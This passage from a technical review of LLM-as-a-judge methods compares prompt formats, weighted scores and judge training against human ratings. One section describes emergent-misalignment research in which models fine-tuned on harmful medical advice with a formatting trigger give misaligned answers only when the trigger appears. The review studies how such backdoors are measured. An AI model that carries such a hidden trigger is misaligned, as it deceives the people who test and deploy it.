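| Score only, with steps | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.386 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| Rate then explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 |
| Analyse then rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 |

Compared with the score-only prompt without steps, analysing before scoring raised the mean by 0.177, more than four times as much as adding the steps did. On coherence, ChatGPT with a written analysis had a higher r than GPT-4 with the score-only form, for which Chiang and Lee calculated 0.581 from Liu and colleagues' released data. GPT-4 stayed ahead on the other three criteria, by 0.155 on relevance.

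Chiang and Lee had expected ChatGPT to justify its ratings when allowed free text, but most of its answers were a single number, as with the score-only form. They conclude that what a model is allowed to write matters more than what it does write. But their free-text prompts also worded the questions differently. The coherence question includes "how well do the sentences in the summary fit together?", which puts a short definition of the criterion right before the answer. The score-only form has only the word "Coherence" there. Some of the gain could come from this reminder. Free text did worse only on relevance, where the question awkwardly combined whether the summary is relevant with whether it contains only important information.

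Chiang and Lee advise people always to ask ChatGPT to explain or analyse. Their dialogue results support this less strongly. Here is r within conversations on Topical-Chat, without steps:

| Prompt | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.431 | 0.507 | 0.631 | 0.666 | 0.559 |
| Free text | 0.572 | 0.523 | 0.676 | 0.747 | 0.630 |
| Rate then explain | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.610 | 0.771 | 0.619 |
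| Analyse then rate | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.603 |

Free text had the highest mean, and the score-only form beat both explaining forms on coherence and engagingness. Over the whole dataset, free text and rate-then-explain were about level, with means of 0.541 and 0.537, well ahead of score only at 0.442. The mean listed for analysing first is higher, at 0.603, but its four values of r match those within conversations to three decimal places. No other row repeats this way, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

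The dialogue prompts describe every score on the scale, while the SummEval prompts only define the criterion. Explanations may have helped less on dialogue because the prompts left less for the judge to infer.

### A rating that comes before its explanation

Analysing first could help because the judge can base the score on the problems it has just written down. Rate-then-explain cannot help in this way, because the judge gives the rating before it writes the rationale. Cutting off the rationale afterwards would leave the ratings unchanged and make the output look like that of the score-only form. Yet r for coherence was 0.557 with rate-then-explain and 0.344 with the score-only form.

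Chiang and Lee conjecture that asking for an explanation steers ChatGPT towards ratings that are easier to explain, and that ratings close to the human ones are easier to explain. They did not test this. One test would be to give ChatGPT different ratings for the same summary, ask it to justify each one, and check whether the justifications get worse as the ratings move away from the human score.

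A more modest explanation is that the request changes the prompt, and any change to a prompt can shift the probabilities of the scores. "Scores ONLY" may lead to quick, conventional ratings, while a request for a rationale resembles the instructions for a careful review. This would also fit the free-text result, where the wording changed but the answers were still mostly bare numbers. Under either explanation, asking for a rationale and stopping the model after the rating keeps the benefit of the request without generating most of the longer answer.

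The order of rating and reasons does affect the scores themselves. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had GPT-4 grade 25 sets of dialogues and return a score and reasons in a structured format. The mean score was 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, although the reasons were similar. The gap shrank when the researchers removed a set of special rules from the prompt. The experiment included no human ratings, so it doesn't show which order is more accurate. But a pass mark set under one order will not carry over to the other, even if both orders rank texts equally well.

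### Temperature and added instructions

To check their advice, Chiang and Lee changed the temperature and then added instructions at the start of the prompt. One told ChatGPT to act as a professional, careful and paid human evaluator, and the other described a helpful, polite and honest AI assistant. This table gives the mean r over the four SummEval criteria. The first row uses 20 answers per text, and the others use five, which Chiang and Lee had found to be enough.

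| Setting | Score only, with steps | Rate then explain | Analyse then rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.386 | 0.498 | 0.524 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.318 | 0.473 | 0.472 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.293 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Human evaluator instruction | 0.292 | 0.473 | 0.497 |
| Helpful assistant instruction | 0.278 | 0.486 | 0.493 |

Both explaining forms beat G-Eval's combination on every criterion in every changed setting. Rate-then-explain was also the steadiest. Its four values under the human evaluator instruction exactly match those at temperature 0.7, which again looks like a copying error. The other rows support the same conclusion.

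Chiang and Lee say that the results for both explaining forms changed little with temperature in almost all cases. That understates the change for analyse-then-rate, whose r for relevance dropped from 0.444 at temperature 1 to 0.319 at 0.3. The score-only results probably dropped because a low temperature makes the repeated answers nearly identical, so their average hardly differs from a single whole-number rating. With rate-then-explain, ChatGPT's most likely rating seems to be good enough that the correlation falls little when its answers stop varying.

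### Steps and explanations together

Steps might be redundant once the judge has to explain itself, or they might give the explanation a better structure. Chiang and Lee tested this in an appendix, on Topical-Chat and only with rate-then-explain:

| | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, no steps | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| r, with steps | 0.554 | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.555 |

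Chiang and Lee take this as further evidence that steps are "not particularly useful", which is harsher than the figures warrant. With steps, three of the four criteria improved by 0.030 to 0.046, and the mean rose by about 0.02. Differences of that size are hard to establish with 360 replies, and they report no test of steps against no steps. The results for Kendall's τ are less favourable to steps. The τ values printed beside the no-steps row repeat those for analyse-then-rate, but another of their tables has what seem to be the right ones. Compared with those, steps raised τ for engagingness from 0.509 to 0.566, lowered it for naturalness from 0.512 to 0.478, and left the other two almost unchanged. The main text describes steps as optional, which is a better summary of these results.

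The experiment did not test steps followed by a written analysis on either dataset. Steps are most likely to make a difference in that combination, because the judge could work through them one at a time for the text it is evaluating.

### Problems in reproducing G-Eval

Chiang and Lee could not match the correlations in the G-Eval preprint even when they ran Liu and colleagues' code on the GPT-4 answers that the group had released. They describe the numbers as quite different. The values of Kendall's τ show where the difference lies:

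| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, with steps | 0.457 | 0.425 | 0.378 | 0.433 |
| Preprint, no steps | 0.454 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.427 |
| Recalculated from released answers | 0.463 | 0.419 | 0.457 | 0.409 |

Coherence and consistency are within 0.01 of the preprint's figures with steps, and relevance is 0.024 lower, but fluency differs much more. Chiang and Lee also found that the prompts behind the released answers included steps for every criterion except fluency. GPT-4 therefore reached 0.457 on fluency without steps, well above the preprint's figure for that condition (0.334) and above its figure with steps (0.378).

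Liu and colleagues reported their largest gain from steps on fluency. If the released answers are the ones behind the preprint's no-steps row, that row is wrong and the gain may not exist. If they come from another run, two runs without steps differ by 0.123, nearly three times the gain in τ that the preprint attributes to the steps. The published paper has higher fluency figures and a smaller gain, so Liu and colleagues may have found a mistake themselves. In either version, the evidence for steps with GPT-4 consists of the small gains on the other three criteria. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* found no average gain from G-Eval-style steps and reported a ρ for fluency of 0.482 with them and 0.480 without.

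Besides using a 1-to-3 scale, the released fluency prompt describes fluency quite differently from the instructions for SummEval's human raters, so Chiang and Lee wrote a replacement. They report, without figures, that the mismatched prompt lowered r significantly when ChatGPT analysed the summary first. They attribute this to ChatGPT following the written criteria more closely when it has to analyse a text by them, which makes wrong criteria more harmful. A team that asks its judge for written reasoning therefore has more reason to check that the prompt's definition matches the one given to its human raters.

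Chiang and Lee also faced more ordinary obstacles. They had limited access to GPT-4, and they had to write most of the Topical-Chat prompts from Mehri and Eskenazi's instructions to raters. In addition, the caption and column headings of G-Eval's dialogue table name different types of correlation.

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, ran G-Eval on SummEval with two open models and again found poor results for fluency. With Gemma 3 27B, Spearman's ρ was 0.55 for coherence, 0.62 for consistency and 0.52 for relevance, about as good as the published GPT-4 results or better. For fluency it was −0.01, and with Qwen 2.5 72B it was −0.07. Herserant and Guigue put Gemma's fluency shortfall at 0.45, but the reference values they use for G-Eval match UniEval's results. Against GPT-4's published fluency correlation of 0.506, the shortfall is over 0.5. They mention different models, altered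 prompts and software versions as possible causes. They reused released code where they could, so they may have inherited the 1-to-3 prompt.

A replication also has to use the same human ratings. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), a judge called Jev had a Pearson correlation of 0.597 with SummEval's experts, 0.061 with its crowd workers and 0.382 with the two groups pooled. Chiang and Lee took their ratings from the G-Eval repository, so different ratings are unlikely to explain why they could not match the preprint.

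### Later tests with other models

Chiang and Lee acknowledge using only one model and two tasks, and they recommend that people test a judge on their own task before relying on it. Their reason for leaving out open models no longer holds. In *SLMJury* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.380 with the SummEval experts, close to ChatGPT's with steps and a score-only form, though the prompts and the grouping of scores may differ. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached only 0.101, so size still matters among small models.

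Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Which is better?*, tested open models on SummEval soon after Chiang and Lee. They had GPT-4 write longer, more complex evaluation steps for two prompts, one based on SummEval's instructions to human raters and the other on G-Eval. They then compared these with the ordinary steps on Orca-7B and Orca-13B. Kendall's τ was 0.002 to 0.035 lower with the complex steps in all four comparisons. The experiment shows only that more elaborate steps were no better, because they did not remove the steps altogether.

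They also asked for a rationale with each score. Compared with the prompt based on the human instructions, τ rose from 0.347 to 0.351 for Orca-7B and fell from 0.447 to 0.422 for Orca-13B, while ChatGPT had gained much more. Poor rationales may be one reason. Kim and colleagues checked 36 from Orca-13B and judged only half to be sound. More than a third contained information found in neither the article nor the summary.

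A stronger judge seems to need written reasoning mainly when the prompt tells it little. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o grade answers to a wide range of tasks, either directly or after writing feedback, and averaged five scores for each answer. These are the correlations with human scores:

| Prompt contains | Score directly | Feedback first |
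|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Feedback made no real difference when the prompt included criteria, but it added 0.065 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, perhaps because GPT-4o then had to work out its own standard and did this better in writing. The criteria described each score, so the pattern agrees with Chiang and Lee's smaller gains on dialogue, where the prompts also had such descriptions.

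Small judges still benefit from reasoning before they give a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and reasoning first raised their average score on a multilingual benchmark from 75.57 to 84.45. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges of text and images on several criteria and found that reasoning first clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters but did little for larger ones. Reasoning can lower agreement on SummEval, but *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (2025) found an exception for coherence, the criterion on which ChatGPT had gained most. The reasoning model o3-mini reached 0.482 on coherence, about 50 per cent above GPT-4o-mini.

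## Averaging over possible scores

G-Eval's weighted score breaks the ties that whole-number scores produce. Averaging also has a mathematical justification, which depends on how one counts errors.

### The best single number

Suppose a judge gives probability p(s) to each score s, and that these probabilities are right, so the human score really will be s with probability p(s). If the judge reports the number a, its expected squared error is

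E(a) = Σ p(s) × (s − a)²

Let m be the mean, Σ p(s) × s. Splitting s − a into (s − m) + (m − a) and multiplying out leaves no cross term, because the deviations s − m average to zero:

E(a) = Σ p(s) × (s − m)² + (m − a)²

The first term is the variance of the distribution, which is the same whatever the judge reports. The second is zero only when a = m. Reporting the mean therefore minimizes the expected squared error, and reporting any other number increases it by the square of that number's distance from the mean.

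The most probable score is the best one to report under a different rule, which treats all wrong scores as equally wrong. A reported score a is an exact match with probability p(a), which is highest at the most probable score. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that anyone who takes a model's most probable answer is implicitly using this rule. Under absolute error, the best score to report is the median.

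Their example is a product review that reads "This keybord is suitable for fast typers". A model gives it one star with probability 0.3, three stars with 0.3 and five stars with 0.4.

| Reported rating | Chance of exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (likeliest) | 0.4 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 0.3 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

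Most papers on judges report a correlation, not a squared error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, prove that the mean is also the best choice for Pearson's r over a whole dataset. Let μ be the expected human score for a text, given what the judge has read. The rest of the human score is noise that the judge cannot predict, so its score j can correlate with the human score h only through μ:

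r(j, h) = r(j, μ) × r(μ, h)

The judge does not affect the second factor. The first factor reaches 1 when j equals μ or increases linearly with it. Kendall's τ_b has no such guarantee, because ties can raise it.

All of this assumes that the judge's probabilities are right. Lukasik and colleagues consider that a fair approximation, because the loss used in pre-training is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities. Yet they found it useful to sharpen the distribution, and for their main results they in effect raised each probability to the fourth power before averaging. Applied to the two summaries in the G-Eval example, this would change the means from 3.20 and 2.70 to 3.08 and 2.83, keeping their order but halving the gap.

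They tested the idea on two tasks, with 16 sampled answers per text from three sizes of Google's PaLM-2. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, the mean lowered the typical error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model, but only from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On star ratings for Amazon reviews, the median lowered the average error by 0.021 for the smallest model and 0.003 for the largest. Larger models sometimes had more concentrated predictions, which leaves less variation to average over. The gain in ranking shrank less with model size. On a measure where 1 means a perfect ordering of the sentence pairs, the mean raised the smallest model from 0.797 to 0.889 and the largest from 0.905 to 0.961.

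### The cost of estimating by sampling

When a provider hides the probabilities, a team has to estimate the mean score from repeated answers. The scores for summaries A and B have variances of 0.96 and 0.91, so with n answers for each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √[(0.96 + 0.91) / n]. With 20 answers per summary, the standard error is about 0.3, and the true difference is 0.5. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take 30 answers per summary, or about 750 if the difference were only 0.1.

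This noise also lowers the correlation with human scores. Suppose the exact means have a correlation of 0.60 with human scores and a standard deviation of 0.5 between texts. Using the average of n sampled answers per text instead multiplies the correlation by √[V / (V + v/n)], where V is the variance of the exact means between texts (0.25) and v is the variance between answers for one text (about 0.94).

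| Answers per text | Standard error of the difference between A and B | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

With one random answer for each summary, A scores higher half the time, B scores higher 22 per cent of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. Chiang and Lee found five answers sufficient for ChatGPT, so its scores for a given text probably varied less than in this example. But variation like that in the table can mislead anyone comparing prompts by sampling, because a prompt that makes the scores vary less will look better even if its true means are no closer to the human scores.

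Using the probabilities directly removes the sampling noise but does not always give a more accurate score. On the sentence pairs, Lukasik and colleagues compared sampling with reading the probabilities of 11 values, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. With the largest of three FLAN-T5 models, the error was 0.676 for sampling, 0.713 for taking the model's most likely answer, and 0.741 for the 11 values. Those values may leave out numbers to which the model assigns high probability, a problem that a scale with only whole numbers avoids.

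### The mean against the likeliest score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained for judging. Each item was a request with two responses, one of them labelled as better. 2,985 items came from RewardBench, in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and 1,132 came from MT-Bench, where they kept only the items on which all the human judges agreed. A judge earned one point for picking the right response and half a point for a tie.

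The judges used three methods. In pointwise scoring, they rated each response on its own, from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, they rated both responses in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking they only named the better one. Wang and colleagues ran both pairwise methods in each order of presentation, because judges can favour a response because of its position. They also ran all three methods with and without a brief explanation before the judgment. Four judges, three methods, two explanation settings and five sets of items make 120 cases, and the mean beat the most likely score in 92 of them.

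These are the accuracies for pointwise scoring, in per cent:

| Judge and dataset | Explanation, likeliest | Explanation, mean | No explanation, likeliest | No explanation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B, RewardBench | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, RewardBench | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |
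| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 81.9 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 74.9 | 78.7 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 59.5 | 62.6 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B, MT-Bench | 72.5 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

Ties account for nearly all of the mean's advantage. When GPT-4o scored without an explanation, its most likely scores for the two responses tied on 17 per cent of RewardBench items, and the mean picked the right response in 72 per cent of those. Since a tie counts as half a point, raising accuracy on these items from 0.5 to 0.72 adds 3.7 points of the mean's total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Where the most likely scores did not tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. A wider scale did not help the most likely score much, since GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often on a scale to 99 than on a scale to 9.

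Wang and colleagues also tried rounding the mean to a whole number, which brought back many of the ties and cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 85.2 per cent, still higher than when they used the likeliest score. They also tried subtracting a penalty from the mean for probability on scores below it. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0 to 88.4 per cent for GPT-4o and from 79.3 to 79.9 per cent for Llama. These gains are too small to justify the extra step in most uses.

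Averaging hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy when it ranked a whole list of responses at once, where there are no tied scores for the mean to separate. Without an intermediate round of pairwise comparisons, its accuracy on MT-Bench was 86.8 per cent with the most likely ranking and 85.9 per cent with an averaged one.

### What a written explanation does to the distribution

With the mean, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of the 40 cases of pointwise and pairwise scoring. Wang and colleagues think explanations do harm because they narrow the distribution. Once a judge has written that a response is poor, it puts almost all its probability on a low score. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, an explanation reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the scale from 1 to 9). On average over the four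 judges, removing the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points, but that of the most likely score by only 1.4.

The explanation hurt mainly the small judges, which did better without it in 24 of their 30 cases, compared with 6 of 10 for GPT-4o. It made little difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o, a strong judge. In the table above, dropping the explanation raised GPT-4o's accuracy with the mean by 0.6 points on RewardBench and lowered it by 0.4 on MT-Bench.

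Pairwise ranking is an exception. When asked to name the better response outright, the three small judges did better with an explanation, as did GPT-4o on MT-Bench. Only GPT-4o on RewardBench did better without one, at 90.5 per cent against 88.6. Prometheus dropped from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent on MT-Bench when it had to answer immediately, far below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two responses in one step is too hard for a small model, so it gains more from reasoning than it loses in the distribution. Asking for a score for each response in the same prompt removed much of the problem, perhaps because the scores serve as an intermediate step.

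Small judges also give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the responses changes. Averaging helps here too, if it is done before a verdict is picked. In one test, Llama could choose either response or a tie. When the researchers took its most likely verdict for each order and then combined the verdicts, it scored 56.7 per cent on RewardBench. When they averaged the probabilities from both orders before picking a verdict, it scored 73.1 per cent. The judge was often much more confident in one order than in the other, and combining only the verdicts discarded that information.

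### Why explanations can help and hurt

Chiang and Lee found large gains from explanations, with ChatGPT grading summaries. The two results are compatible, partly because the experiments averaged over different things. If c is an explanation that the judge might write and m(c) is its mean score after writing it, the mean over everything the judge might do is

m = Σ p(c) × m(c)

Suppose that half of a judge's explanations of the Buckingham Palace summary mention that "he" refers to the wrong person and lead to a coherence score of 2, while the other half omit this and lead to a 4. After any single explanation, the judge puts nearly all its probability on one score, so the mean of its distribution is about 2 or about 4. Only an average over many explanations is near 3, and with 20 of them the standard error is 0.22. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 answers, each with its own explanation. Wang and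 colleagues had the judge write one explanation by always choosing the most likely next word, then used the score distribution that followed. They did not test averages over many explanations, and they used only one explanation prompt for each method.

Averaging cannot be the only reason, since Chiang and Lee also averaged 20 answers for the score-only prompts. Their explanations must have improved the scores themselves, or at least made them less noisy. The tasks also differ. ChatGPT graded summaries on one named criterion and was evaluated by correlation, which depends on ordering the summaries correctly across the whole range of scores. Wang and colleagues' judges had to pick the better of two chatbot responses and lost half a point for every tie, so a narrower distribution directly lowers their accuracy. The rest of the prompt matters too, as Yamauchi and colleagues found that explanations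 had almost no effect when the prompt included criteria.

No experiment has compared using no explanation, one explanation and many explanations on the same texts. Until one does, it is safest to assume that a team using one explanation per text will not get the gains that came from using 20 explanations.

### Training a judge on its expected score

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) aims to keep both the explanation and the mean score. Ordinary training treats scores as unrelated words, so if the right score is 1, a judge is penalised equally for putting probability on 5 or on 2. *TRACT* instead penalises the squared distance between the right score and the judge's mean score after it has written an explanation. It adds the ordinary loss so that the judge also learns to write the explanation.

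Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from explanations by GPT-4. In the second, it writes its own explanation for every training text, the researchers replace its scores with the original ones, and they train a fresh copy of the starting model on this new set. The second stage matters because a judge in use has to rely on its own explanations. After the first stage, the model's typical error on the training texts was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's explanations but 0.63 when it read its own. After the second, the error was 0.45 with either the explanations it had trained on or new ones.

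The table gives average Pearson correlations over four test sets for versions of Mistral-7B:

| Explanation first | Training loss | Score taken | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | Printed score | 0.488 |
| Yes | Ordinary | Printed score | 0.557 |
| No | Squared error | Mean | 0.623 |
| Yes (TRACT) | Squared error and ordinary | Mean | 0.650 |

Explanations helped less once the judge's score used the whole distribution. They added 0.069 with printed scores but 0.027 with squared-error training and the mean, even though the model had been trained on its own explanations in the second case. The benefit of the mean is clearest in a version trained on its own explanations with the ordinary loss. Changing only from printed scores to the mean raised its result from 0.521 to 0.617.

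These figures only partly measure agreement with people, because GPT-4 produced the training scores and one of the four test sets comes from the same collection. TRACT reached 0.931 on that set and between 0.518 and 0.593 on the other three.

*REAL* applies the method to reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and learns from rewards. For each training text, the model writes 16 explanations. Training makes explanations more likely if they lead to an expected score close to the right one, and it also corrects the score probabilities directly. This raised the average correlation for a Mistral-7B model already trained with TRACT from 0.632 to 0.679. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation was 0.527 without further training, 0.626 with squared-error training and 0.710 with reinforcement learning.

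The distribution was essential to this gain. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead based the reward on the squared error of the most likely score, the result (0.634) was hardly better than the model's starting point. That rule gives the same reward to two explanations that both lead to a 5, even if their expected scores are 4.99 and 4.70. The full method can identify which one left the judge more confident in the right answer.

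Averaging over several explanations barely improved judges with this training. The correlation was 0.679 with one explanation and 0.681 with either four or ten. Chiang and colleagues likewise found that TRACT's results stayed about the same with more explanations, while models that printed their scores improved. This suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of repeated sampling during grading.

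For a judge without such training, taking the mean may help very little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that it raised Pearson's r only from 0.436 to 0.437 for an untrained Qwen3-8B, and from 0.591 to 0.607 for Prometheus-2-7B. Kendall's τ fell from 0.403 to 0.395 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.493 to 0.478 for Prometheus-2-7B because the mean breaks ties, an effect also seen in G-Eval.

### Weighted scores in research on emergent misalignment

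Safety researchers use weighted scores to count harmful answers. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful text, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) follows a protocol from two 2025 studies. The model answers eight open questions, such as what it would do as world leader, 50 times each. GPT-4o then gives each answer two weighted scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherency. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherency.

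The second condition excludes garbled text from the count. Here "coherency" describes a single chatbot answer, so it is closer to SummEval's fluency than to its coherence.

Saxena considers the weighted score more reliable than the most likely one because it includes the judge's uncertainty. That is a good argument for an average score, but the weighted score can put individual answers on the wrong side of a cut-off. Suppose answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned, and the judge gives an answer 10 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4. The mean is 38, so the answer does not count as misaligned, although the probability of a score below 30 is 0.6. If the judge instead gives 35 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, the mean is 21 and the answer does count, although the probability of a score below 30 is only 0.4. If the aim is to put each answer on the right side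 of the cut-off, it is better to add up the probability below 30 and check whether it exceeds one half.

This is unlikely to matter for Saxena's main result. Qwen 2.5 14B was trained on harmful medical advice in which every request carried a particular formatting instruction. It then gave misaligned answers 22.8 per cent of the time when the instruction was present and never when it was absent. This could matter for small differences, though. Without the instruction, the rates were 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, or about one and four answers out of 400.

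### Which models still give out probabilities

The weighted score requires token probabilities, which providers usually supply as logarithms, or "logprobs". In late 2026, providers mostly do not offer them for the main commercial reasoning models.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this service ignores requests for logprobs and always returns an empty field. Each request can return only one answer, so 20 answers take 20 requests. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, so a developer cannot ask for the most likely score, and a single score from these models is a random draw.

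OpenAI's reasoning models do not return logprobs. A developer quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, and a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Some later models let developers switch reasoning off. GPT-5.1 then returns logprobs, but a user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that they disappear when the request also requires a fixed output structure, as requests to judges commonly do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* still lists a setting with no reasoning. However, OpenAI says in its guide to reasoning models that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models reject that setting, so developers cannot get logprobs from its newest flagship models by switching reasoning off.

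Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's cloud platform, but developers have since reported losing them. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro used to work but began to fail. The thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports missing support in Gemini 3.6 Flash as well. Users disagree about Gemini 2.5, so a team that relies on it should test its own access first.

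Open-weight models are the reliable alternative, because anyone who runs one can read its whole distribution. With a closed reasoning model, a team can still sample complete answers and average the scores. Each answer comes with new reasoning, so the average reflects variation in the reasoning as well as in the scores that follow it, whereas a single set of logprobs covers only one line of reasoning. This costs more, because the team pays for 20 rounds of reasoning to get 20 answers, while GPT-4o needed to generate only one digit. The team can reduce the cost by sampling a few answers for every text and adding more only where the scores disagree or two texts have close scores.

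## From a holistic prompt to a full rubric

Averaging can improve the scores from almost any prompt, but it doesn't show how much the prompt should contain. Liu and colleagues and Chiang and Lee compared structured prompts only with other prompts that named a criterion. In later experiments, Murugadoss and colleagues added instructions to a holistic prompt, and Yamauchi and colleagues removed parts of a full rubric. Their results seem to conflict, because the details made little difference in the first experiment and a large difference in the second.

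### Adding instructions level by level

Murugadoss and colleagues used eight datasets of human ratings, which cover 34 criteria in total. Their holistic prompt gives the judge a text and asks it to rate the quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next prompt adds only the name of the criterion, such as "Logicality". The full rubric adds a definition of the criterion and a description of each score. It defines Logicality as how far a story obeys common sense, and describes a story that scores 1 as "full of absurd things". The definitions and descriptions come from each dataset's guidelines for human raters, so the full rubric gives the judge roughly the same guidance the raters had.

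None of the prompts includes a reference answer or calls for written reasoning. In an earlier version of the paper, Murugadoss and colleagues say they averaged 20 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.3. They also print longer prompts there, and the ones that name a criterion include an instruction to base the whole decision on the rubric. Some of the effect of naming a criterion may come from that instruction.

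These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings, averaged over the criteria:

| Judge | Holistic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Mean | 0.304 | 0.341 | 0.358 |

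On average, naming the criterion helped about twice as much as adding the rest of the rubric. The full rubric barely improved the two GPT models beyond what the name had done, but it raised Llama 3 8B by a further 0.058 and Mistral by 0.052. With the full rubric, Phi-3 lost most of what it had gained from the name. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that Phi-3's own understanding of each criterion was closer to the raters' than its interpretation of the written rubric.

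The reported benefit of more detailed rubrics is at most 4 per cent. This must be an average, because Llama 3 8B's correlation rose by 0.096 between the holistic prompt and the full rubric. Still, the choice of judge mattered more than the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo with the holistic prompt agreed with people better than any other judge did with the full rubric.

A rubric also cannot supply a skill that the judge lacks. For the logical correctness of answers to problems, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.68, against 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 Turbo gave low scores to wrong solutions. The other judges rated most of them very good, presumably because they could not find the mistakes.

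### What the name of a criterion can change

With a holistic prompt, a judge gives each summary one overall score, which researchers may then compare with ratings for coherence or for fluency. The score can match both sets of ratings only to the extent that coherent summaries also tend to be fluent. The gain from naming a criterion in the prompt therefore measures how well the judge can tell the criteria apart.

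A simple model shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that the human rating for criterion k is h = g + u, where g is the general quality of the text and u is whatever is specific to that criterion. The judge's score is

j = g + a × u + e

where e is noise and a is the weight that the judge gives to the specific part. With a holistic prompt, a is 0. If a is 1, the judge gives that part as much weight as people do. Let g, u and e be independent, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The correlation is then

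r = (0.5 + 0.5a) / √(1.5 + 0.5a²)

This gives 0.41 for a = 0, 0.47 for a = 0.15 and 0.71 for a = 1. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation rose from 0.414 to 0.468, about the same increase as between a = 0 and a = 0.15. If g instead makes up 70 per cent of the variance in human ratings, the same rise implies a weight of about 0.3. Some of u is disagreement between raters, which no judge could predict, so a real judge could not reach 0.71. Even so, a small gain from the criterion's name suggests that the judge still responds mostly to general quality.

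The gain varied a lot between datasets. This table gives averages over the judges, in order of the total gain from the holistic prompt to the full rubric:

| Dataset | Texts | Holistic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
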